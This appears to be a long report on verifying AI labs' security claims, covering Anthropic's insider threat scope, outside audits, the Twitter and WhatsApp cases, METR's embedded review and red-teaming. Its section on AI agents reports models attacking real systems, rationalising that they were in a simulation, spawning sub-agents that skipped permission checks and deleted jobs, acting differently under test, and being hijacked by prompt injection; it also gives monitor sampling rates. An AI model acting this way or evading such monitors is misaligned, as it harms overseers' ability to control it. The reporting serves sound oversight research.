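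Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He guessed a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic had made a specific promise and did not seem to be keeping it, though he didn't think its choice was especially reckless.

Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partners. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the May change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its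 current level.

Karnofsky's argument about scope works only if cloud staff count as insiders. He thought they did, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support him. He thought it natural to group everyone with authorised access together, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and the company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. He and they had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and he estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

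One participant searched RAND's report on weight security for the word "insider", but the report doesn't settle the question. It gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which suggests that there are others, yet almost every mention of insiders concerns employees.

Habryka has the better reading of Anthropic's text. The footnote explains the words "internal employees", and Anthropic, in giving its reasons for the change, referred to the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. A separate requirement had Anthropic document how models in partners' environments would meet the same criteria. Karnofsky's doubts about the practical danger seem reasonable, and Habryka's own estimate of it was low.

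Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people authorised to access the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he did not know why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka pointed out that most data-centre managers and cloud executives are presumably not authorised to access the weights. Under Karnofsky's narrower definition they would not be sophisticated insiders, so the promise to stop corporate espionage would apply to them after all. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but said he was not confident of it.

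Another participant argued that cloud hardware already prevents this. Amazon designed its Nitro system, which runs its cloud servers, so that no employee can access customers' data, whatever their privileges. The security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. If this is right, physical access to a server does not give anyone access to the weights on it.

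Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections. He also cited an Anthropic paper describing what data centres would need to withstand such attackers, and took it to imply that data centres did not yet meet those requirements. The Nitro design is good evidence of protection against a curious or dishonest technician, but weaker evidence of protection against a whole company that controls the building and hardware and has its executives' backing. NCC Group's findings about Amazon don't extend to Google or Microsoft.

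The dispute ended without agreement, though Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the point. Habryka had suggested excluding the major cloud providers by name, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. Any of these changes would have helped staff. Without them, an Anthropic engineer who learned in 2025 that a cloud company's employee could access the weights could not have known whether this contradicted Anthropic's claim. The policy also left judgment calls about its interpretation to an Anthropic official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who might have overruled the engineer on what the policy meant even if the engineer had proved the facts.

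### The scope in August 2026

Fifteen months after the change, and after completely rewriting the policy, Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders from its threat model. Its August 2026 Risk Report kept corporate espionage in scope, so it still matters whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders or as a competitor's spies.

Anthropic's explanation changed, however, from calling this protection unwarranted in 2025 to saying in 2026 that no frontier developer could provide it. According to the security blog's account in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company also expected theft to become more attractive as it made it harder to extract its models' abilities in other ways, for example by checking customers more strictly. This weakens the 2025 argument that people seeking an unguarded model would be more likely to use a jailbreak than steal one. thezvi objected to keeping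 the ASL-3 scope for the company's newer models, and wrote that the theft of Model 2, an unreleased model described in the report, would be extremely bad.

Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard, that the industry eventually contain even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic writes that this would probably require rules for internal use of the models, and enough separation of duties, technical controls or monitoring to stop people from getting round them. The restrictions would have to cover internal tools with fewer safeguards than the public products, as well as unauthorised changes to the models.

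If a company claimed to meet this standard, its staff would again have a claim they could test. A privileged engineer who could remove a model's safeguards without anyone else's involvement would have direct evidence against the claim. So would someone who processed access requests and saw that the chief executive's requests skipped the usual approval. Anthropic has not claimed to meet the standard, so for now such a discovery there would show only that the company falls short of its own recommendation.

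The recommendation might also settle the dispute about cloud companies. Anthropic suggests that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If the big cloud companies joined such a regime, a developer could openly leave them out of its threat model, without calling their employees insiders.

### AI agents as insiders

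In version 3.4, Anthropic now uses "insiders" to mean "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It plans to collect records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by either group. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, can hold the same kinds of permission as an engineer. Under the 2025 definition, an agent with access to systems that process weights would be a sophisticated insider, and so outside the scope of ASL-3.

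The reasons for excluding human insiders apply poorly to AI agents. Anthropic's reason was that only a small number of employees might be capable of theft, and Karnofsky's was that the company has an interest in keeping that group small and vetted. But a company can start many agents in an afternoon, and one agent can start others. Fear of dismissal or prison deters many people but may have no effect on an agent.

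An agent can also do damage without any plan to harm the company. Anthropic's models have attacked real systems during tests. In one incident, the model recognised that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Rep. Casar's office wrote in its follow-up letter that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest of these incidents went undetected for about three months.

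A security gap that falls outside Anthropic's ASL-3 claim might still contradict what the company says about its own AI agents. In the August report, Anthropic lists model weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by its AI systems, and it argues that catastrophic harm from several kinds of misaligned behaviour is likely to be mitigated. Suppose an engineer finds that a privileged account can access model weights without a second approval. The ASL-3 claim doesn't cover this gap when the risk is from human insiders. But if agents run under similar accounts, the gap weakens Anthropic's argument that it can contain its AI systems.

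Greenblatt's point about hacked accounts applies here. An outsider may be able to hijack an agent through prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document lead the agent to obey someone other than its user. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. It argues that if hijacking worked well, people would already be using it to get free computing, and no large operation of that kind is known. This is decent evidence against large-scale hijacking but weaker evidence against theft, because a thief would need to succeed only once.

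Engineers can examine agents in ways they cannot examine colleagues. They can often see their own agents' permissions and find out whether the company records what the agents do. This would have been useful before an agent at Anthropic deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster. Old instructions had led the main agent to start others that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic had no monitoring record to confirm that the deletion was a mistake. The company has since added controls that it says would very likely have blocked this, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

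Recording an agent's work also doesn't mean that anyone has looked at it. Anthropic's monitors check all the output of some common agent tools but only small samples of other traffic. The incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI all happened where one monitor checked 0.2% of the traffic. About 50 cases a week reach human reviewers. An engineer may know that the company records an agent's work but not how likely anyone is to notice a problem in it.

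With permission, staff can also run an agent through the same situation many times, which they can't do with a person. A few runs may not be enough, because harmful behaviour may be rare. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with the normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. Ten of the runs (8%) led to unauthorised actions against real targets. If every run had that same chance, a tester who did ten runs would see no such action about 43% of the time, and would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

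Even many clean runs may not show that an agent is safe, because it may behave differently when it recognises a test. After investigating its models' attacks on outside systems, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

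### What an employee can test for each attacker

The table combines Anthropic's scope in 2025 and 2026 with what an employee could observe in the course of normal work or authorised testing.

| Attacker | In scope? | What an employee can test | What a gap would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside criminals | Yes | Whether keys, device checks and approvals work as described, and whether a gap requires an insider's own key or laptop | Strong evidence against the claim |
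| Ordinary staff | Yes in 2025, and not among the exclusions reported in 2026 | Whether accounts without authorised access stay shut out of weight systems | Strong evidence against the claim, if the company never meant to give the access |
| Privileged staff | No | What their own access allows, and whether it requires a second approval | Little, unless an outsider with a hacked account could use the same gap |
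| Cloud staff | Disputed | What contracts and certificates require, but rarely what happens in the data centre | Depends on whether "insider" includes them |
| States | Only for broad, untargeted attacks | Whether colleagues install updates promptly and basic controls work, but not what a state could do | Evidence against the claim only if a simpler attack would also succeed |
| AI agents | Outside ASL-3 if they count as sophisticated insiders, but covered by Anthropic's separate case on misaligned AI | Their permissions and records, and their behaviour in repeated authorised trials | Little about the ASL-3 claim, but possibly a lot about whether the company can contain its AI systems |

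## What do outside audits establish, and what can they miss?

Business customers who want more than a technology company's word about its security usually ask for an attestation, a formal opinion from an outside firm. The most common kinds are the SOC 2 report and the ISO 27001 certificate, which Anthropic and OpenAI both offer customers. These documents are good evidence that a company operates the controls it describes, but they don't show that its model weights are safe from theft, and they may not cover the systems that store the weights.

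### How a security attestation works

SOC 2 is a reporting standard of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A company's managers decide which system the report will cover and which of five categories of criteria to include, of which only security is required. They then write a description of the system and its controls, and sign a statement that the description is fair and the controls meet the criteria. An accounting firm, which the company chooses and pays, tests that statement.

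In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. To test an approval rule, for example, the auditor might ask for a list of all access requests in the period, pick some and look for an approval on each. The auditor reports any exceptions and gives an opinion. A clean opinion means the controls gave "reasonable assurance" of meeting the criteria, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

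An auditor who checks a sample of records is likely to find common failures but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a company had 5,000 access requests in a year and the auditor examines a random 25. If 10% of the requests lacked an approval, the auditor has a 93% chance of finding at least one of them. The chance falls to 40% if 2% lacked one, and to 0.5% if only a single request did, though one unapproved request may be enough for a theft.

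Auditors also draw their sample from the company's own list of requests for access to the weights. They try to check that such lists are complete, but someone who reached the weights without making a request would not appear on one. An engineer who noticed an automated job reading the weights might therefore know of a gap that auditors could not find by sampling requests.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security risks. The company decides what the certification will cover, assesses its own risks and records which of 93 reference controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. A certification body reads the documents, then visits to see whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. Certification shows that the company manages its risks in an orderly way. The company itself decides which risks to accept, so two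 certified companies can have very different defences.

Neither standard ranks attackers as RAND's levels do, so a lab could have a clean report and still be unable to stop a criminal syndicate. SOC 2 also lets a company leave its suppliers' controls out of the report and refer readers to the suppliers' own audits. An AI lab's report could therefore leave out the controls at the data centres where its models run.

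The choice of which system to audit matters even more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company may guard its public service with login checks, rate limits and abuse monitoring while leaving its weight storage comparatively exposed. An auditor who examined only the service could write an accurate report that still gives readers a false impression of the company's security. Customers normally receive SOC 2 reports under a confidentiality agreement, so the public often sees only a logo. An employee who can read the audit's scope and knows where the weights are stored can at least check whether the audit covered that storage.

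### Twitter's decade of outside assessments

Twitter had to undergo outside security assessments for ten years before its own security chief accused it of serious failings. In 2009, intruders twice gained administrative control of the service. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Twitter had given almost all its employees administrative control while assuring users that it protected their private information. Twitter settled, and the FTC's final order in March 2011 barred it from misrepresenting its security for 20 years. The order also required a comprehensive security programme and, for ten years, an assessment by an independent professional every two years.

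The assessor had to describe Twitter's safeguards, explain why they suited a company of its size and kind, and certify that the programme gave reasonable assurance of protecting users' nonpublic information. The order did not limit how many employees could access live systems or require the assessor to attempt a break-in. In a 2018 study of such orders, the lawyer Megan Gray objected that these assessments were not audits in the usual sense, because assessors could rely heavily on what the company told them.

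Peiter Zatko, a hacker known as Mudge, became Twitter's security chief in November 2020, a few months after intruders tricked employees and took over the accounts of politicians and celebrities. Twitter fired him in January 2022. In July he filed a complaint with the FTC and other US authorities, and the press published it in August. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order. He also alleged that about half of the staff had access to live systems and user data, about half of the company's 500,000 servers ran outdated software, and about 30% of employees' computers had software updates turned off.

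Zatko alleged that executives told directors that 92% of employees' computers had security software installed, but not that the software had found about a third of the machines to be insecure. Even if the 92% figure was accurate, it could have misled the directors, and an auditor who checked only whether the software was installed would have confirmed it.

Twitter denied the allegations. It said it had dismissed Zatko for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and called his account a false narrative that was full of inaccuracies and lacked important context.

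Two legal cases supported some of Zatko's concerns but did not settle the main dispute. In August 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said that a second employee had looked up data on thousands of accounts in 2015. The case was evidence that staff access had been a real danger, though well before Zatko arrived. In May 2022, before his complaint, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle government charges about phone numbers and email addresses that users had given it to secure their accounts. Twitter had used them to target advertising between 2013 and 2019, and disclosed this itself in 2019. Several of the required assessments fell within those years.

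Nobody is known to have publicly tested most of the other allegations. Elon Musk cited them when he tried to back out of buying Twitter, but he completed the purchase in October 2022, before the case went to trial. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on Zatko's figures for servers, laptops or staff access.

So it would be unfair to conclude that the assessors certified something false. The ten years of assessments ended in 2021 and covered only part of Zatko's time at the company. An assessor could also have honestly certified the programme while half the staff had access to live systems, if Twitter had approved that access under its own rules. The term "reasonable assurance" is about as hard to refute as "highly protected". Zatko's figures were much easier to check, because anyone with the right records could count the accounts and servers.

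### Who finds misconduct

Studies of fraud suggest that employees uncover far more of it than outside auditors do. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners examined 1,921 cases for its 2024 report on fraud by employees, managers and owners. Tips revealed 43% of the cases and external audits 3%. Employees gave slightly more than half of the tips, so their tips revealed about 22% of all cases. More than four-fifths of the victim organisations had outside auditors for their financial statements, so a lack of auditors does not explain the difference.

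The difference is smaller for larger companies and larger frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at big US companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with about 17% of the detections and auditors with about 10%. Industry regulators and the media each accounted for about 13%, and the US securities regulator for 7%.

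These are shares of detected frauds, so we can't use them to work out how many frauds each group missed. They also don't show that one employee is better at finding fraud than one auditor, since a company has many more employees than auditors, and the employees are there all year.

The figures also apply only partly to security. Fraud has a perpetrator and usually leaves money missing, so a colleague may notice it. A weak control may harm nobody for years, and the people who work with it may think it is normal. Financial auditors look for large errors in the accounts, whereas a SOC 2 auditor tests security controls directly and might do better than 3%. Security auditors' successes are less visible because a company can fix a problem before anyone publishes the result.

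The comparison fits best when people inside a company know that its public statement is wrong. An engineer who knows that an advertised control doesn't exist is much like a bookkeeper who knows that a sale never happened. But employees can't send a tip about a weakness none of them has noticed, and a skilled outsider may have a better chance of finding it.

### What Anthropic submits to

Anthropic has promised outside checks beyond the attestations it offers customers, but they focus on procedure and the dangers of its models. An outsider conducting the roughly annual procedural review under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) could check whether the company published its Risk Reports on time and shared the unredacted versions with enough employees. The company could pass this review even if its limits on outbound data were too weak to stop a theft.

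External reviewers assess the substance of a Risk Report, but the policy requires their review only when two conditions are both met. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The company must also have redacted so much that public readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

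Anthropic may soon meet the capability condition. The threshold includes an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company appeared to have already met it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

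The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report meets the condition about redactions. According to the policy, the many employees who receive the unredacted report can object if they think the public version is too heavily redacted. So staff who can't publish what they know can still argue for showing it to an outsider.

The terms for reviewers are fairly strong. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, such as being related or living together. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the report and the company's conduct during the review, but they can't disclose confidential information.

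Anthropic requires the reviewers of its Risk Reports to have expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. It doesn't require them to know about network security, though it may divide a report among specialists. Even a security specialist would mainly read the company's account of its controls and ask questions about it, without necessarily seeing the records behind it. A SOC 2 auditor does examine records, but perhaps not those of the system that stores the model weights. The published policy doesn't require an outsider to test the controls around the weights, though labs do sometimes invite outsiders to attack their systems.

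Anthropic began to give some outsiders more access in September 2026. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published that month, the company said that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, could speak directly to staff and could verify that it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The listed tasks were evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards; they did not include protecting weights from theft. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

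In October, Anthropic announced the same kind of access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its conclusions. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

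### Proposals for deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine AI companies as a whole, including their models, management, computing hardware and weight storage. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit. An AAL does not measure how secure the company is, so an auditor could conclude with great confidence that its defences are poor.

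| Level | Length | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous model abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Negligence, basic failures of security controls, and differences between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in systems they did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
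| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-2 is the lowest level that would be much use for checking a security claim, because AAL-1 auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. The researchers recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and expected it to become practical by mid-2026. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

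How much confidence an audit can give also depends on whether the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at AAL-1. METR said at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. Such an audit is therefore more likely to help an employee who suspects an honest mistake than one who suspects a cover-up.

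Even a careful audit goes out of date, because a company can change a filter, an access rule or a connection between systems the day after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining security culture and other things that change slowly once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing systems automatically. They also suggest that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and that an audit lapse when those conditions change.

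The researchers use failures in other industries to warn about conflicts of interest and misplaced trust. Accountants who earned most of their income from a few large clients failed to stop the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Boeing's 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of letting a company certify too much of its own work. The researchers also describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits, but the warnings apply to those organisations too.

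### What METR found with inside access

In November 2026 METR showed that outsiders with enough access can correct an AI company's public account. The correction was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not the security of its model weights.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

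The difference mattered because a doubling was close to the line at which Anthropic's policy treats AI progress as dangerously fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

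The evaluators also made their own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The work resembled an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but it covered one question instead of a whole company.

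METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's internal index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's sentence may still be true, but it sounded more certain than the evidence allowed.

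The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different figure. A second opinion from someone who saw the evidence is better than the company's word alone, but readers still have to take it on trust.

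Anthropic employees with the unredacted report could have compared it with the public version, as METR did. But METR had an agreement that let it publish its conclusion, and the employees presumably did not.

### What auditors have that staff lack

Independence makes it easier for outside auditors to deliver bad news. An engineer who contradicts the company may lose a salary, shares and friends at work, while an outside auditor risks losing a client. That risk can still create a serious conflict of interest if the client is important enough, which is why Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

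Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR fails this test. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also objected that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR corrected the August report seven weeks later, which is some evidence against the first objection but doesn't answer the other two. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain publicly but could not insist on staying.

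Pressure can also come from the authority that ordered the audit. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) told a court that the FTC had tried to influence the company's new assessor, the accounting firm Ernst & Young, before the assessment began. The government disputed this, and the judge refused to end the order that required the assessment.

Auditors can look for problems systematically by starting from a list of requirements, choosing a sample from the whole company and asking for the records. Staff mostly notice the faults that their own work reveals. Auditors can also treat a refusal as a finding. Brundage and colleagues recommend that they draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds information without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. An engineer who asks another team for its logs and gets no answer usually learns only that the team is busy or doesn't share them.

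Staff can see only their own employer's systems, so it is almost impossible for them to compare its security with that of other companies. An engineer may know that the security team took a day to respond to an alarm but not whether other labs take an hour or a week. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the dangers from AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A similar exercise on model-weight security could show which lab's defences were unusually weak, even if the auditors could publish few details.

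Auditors still depend on staff to tell them where the records differ from daily practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend that, from AAL-2 upwards, auditors interview employees across several departments about how the company makes decisions in practice. For the highest levels of assurance, they also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for reporting what a company has hidden. An employee could, for example, tell an auditor about an unrecorded route to the weights, which no sample of the company's records would include.

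## What does red-teaming by employees reveal?

Employees can tell an auditor only about weaknesses that somebody has noticed. To look for unnoticed ones, a company can authorise some of its staff to attack its own systems, a practice called internal red-teaming. A red team can also measure things that most engineers never see, such as how long the security team takes to notice a large transfer of data.

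### Internal exercises and penetration tests

The usual alternative to red-teaming by employees is a penetration test, in which a company hires an outside firm to try to break into certain systems and report what it finds. Employees and outside testers may use the same techniques, but they start from different positions. The table shows typical arrangements, though contracts and companies vary a lot.

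| | Outside penetration test | Exercise by employees |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | Public information, sometimes with documents or an ordinary account from the client | How the systems fit together, where the exceptions are and what has gone wrong before |
| Access | Whatever the contract grants | The permissions of a real employee, or a copy of them |
| Duration | Often one to three weeks | Up to several months, with repeats |
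| Choice of targets | A list agreed with the client | Often a goal, with the route left to the testers, but managers approve the goal |
| Who receives the result | The client, who may show customers a summary | The security team and its managers, sometimes a wider internal audience |

Employees' inside knowledge helps because outside tests are short. Two testers working for two weeks put in four person-weeks. The attackers at SL3 on RAND's scale are ten people working for several months, or about 170 person-weeks if they take four months. Employees already know much of what a criminal group would spend those months finding out. But an exercise can be too easy if they rely on something no outsider could have learned, so a careful team records which inside facts it needed.

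Testers could measure the detection time by sending out a harmless file as large as the weights and waiting for someone to stop them. But each exercise would give only one measurement. A security team that misses 20% of such attempts would still catch all of three exercises about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and the company would need 14 exercises for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

### The WhatsApp exercise

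Companies rarely publish the results of internal red-team exercises, and one of the few detailed accounts comes from a lawsuit. In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former security manager at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, alleging that it had retaliated against him and dismissed him for reporting weak security. Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025) includes the 115-page filing. The details of the exercise are Baig's allegations.

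Baig says he became WhatsApp's head of security in February 2021, after working at PayPal and Capital One. That September he ran a red-team exercise with Meta's Central Security team. They found that any engineer with access to the live systems could copy or move user data, such as contact lists, without leaving a trace. About 1,500 engineers had this access, including all of WhatsApp's own and some from elsewhere in Meta. The exercise did not cover message content, which WhatsApp encrypts.

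The testers could probably have reached the figure of 1,500 by showing what one engineer's access allowed and then counting the people who had the same access. An outside tester with a borrowed account might have been able to demonstrate the access but would have needed the company's records to count the people who had it. Somebody also had to check the defenders' logs to establish that the copying left no trace. In describing the exercise, Baig doesn't say how long it lasted, how many testers took part or what rules they followed, so it is hard to judge how difficult the attack was.

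Baig and the Central Security team posted their report to an internal group of about 1,700 WhatsApp employees, mostly engineers and engineering managers. He says he then raised his concerns about five times in a year with a senior manager, who ignored them and directed him to other work.

In the spring of 2022, an internal audit initiated by Meta's board rated unmonitored production access a "high risk" because an engineer could bring down the whole service. Baig thought this had the same root cause as the problem he had already found with the red team. His team proposed a permanent record of engineers' actions and a filter for harmful commands, but by his account the director responsible did not commit to the work until the auditors took the matter to their own manager.

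Meta's Central Security team finished another exercise in May 2024. Baig says it was the first to focus on the risk of data leaving the company, and believes it happened because he had written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that January. This time, he says, the company prevented staff from printing or copying the findings and marked them as confidential legal communications. A company has good reason to restrict a list of open weaknesses, but Baig alleges that nobody had ordered the exercise to obtain legal advice and that the label was really meant to keep the report out of court.

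Baig also says Meta told Ireland's data protection regulator that technical controls kept Meta staff away from WhatsApp user data. He disputed this, alleging that between 20,000 and 65,000 employees could open some of the tables holding such data, although fewer than 3,000 had completed the training on how to handle it. An employee with the access lists could check this by counting, without attacking anything.

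Meta rejects Baig's account. CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* (2025) quotes a WhatsApp vice president who said that the company had dismissed Baig for poor performance and that he was making "distorted claims". A spokesman said that Baig had never been head of security, that his title was software engineering manager, and that several security specialists ranked above him. WhatsApp also shared letters from US labour regulators dismissing his retaliation complaint. In one, the regulators wrote that his reports were probably not objectively reasonable, as the law requires, and that the company had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour. In the statements CyberScoop reported, WhatsApp didn't give its own figure for how many engineers could access user data.

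The court case has not settled the matter either. In March 2026 a magistrate judge dismissed the suit because Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of the kind the whistleblower law covers, but she let him try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta has asked her to permanently dismiss the fourth version of his complaint. Meta argues that he still hasn't shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his reports. The court could rule on these questions of employment and securities law without deciding whether the red team was right. The public still can't read the red team's report, which some 1,700 employees could apparently have read in 2021.

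### Anthropic's comparison with its bug bounty

Insiders and outsiders seldom attack the same target under the same conditions, so it is hard to measure whether insiders find more flaws. Anthropic came fairly close to such a comparison in 2026, in a test of its safeguards against misuse. Its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find flaws, has had hundreds of participants. In February the company set a goal of developing an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all those participants combined. The jailbreaks had to get past classifiers, the filters that block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons.

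Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets the company has met or changed, lists this one as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties the company had run between April and September. The comparison covered 24 combinations of eight bounty questions and three generations of classifier. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

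Anthropic judged its own success. The goal was to report whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty, and the company concluded that they were. It had published the goal more than seven months earlier, which made it harder to redefine success afterwards, but the goal did not mention the 24 combinations or how to score them. The comparison also covered only biological weapons, and eight questions used three times provide less evidence than 24 separate ones. Still, 23 wins and no losses is a wide margin, and a different scoring method probably wouldn't reverse the result.

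The result doesn't show that Anthropic's employees are better at this than outsiders, because an automated system did the work. The company didn't say in its October announcement whether the system had inside information, such as how strongly a classifier reacted to each attempt. If it did, part of its advantage came from that access; otherwise, an outsider with enough computing power might be able to do the same, which would be less reassuring.

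The test also provides no evidence about whether someone could steal model weights. A jailbreak attempt takes little effort and the tester can quickly see whether it worked, so software can make many of them. But an attack on a company's network may interrupt real work, and its outcome depends partly on how people respond. A comparable test of weight security would give employees and an outside firm the same target and amount of time. No AI lab appears to have published one.

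For weight security, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) instead sets a goal of completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The public version is redacted, but all full-time employees receive the full one, so some of them can check whether the company has made the improvements. They would still need a red-team exercise to find out whether the improvements stop an attacker.

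### Outsiders with an employee's access

A company can also bring in outsiders and let them work much as its own staff do. OpenAI did this from 21 July to 11 August 2026 with one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents for misaligned behaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they could read the company's code, the monitoring system's settings and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several previously unknown gaps in the monitoring.

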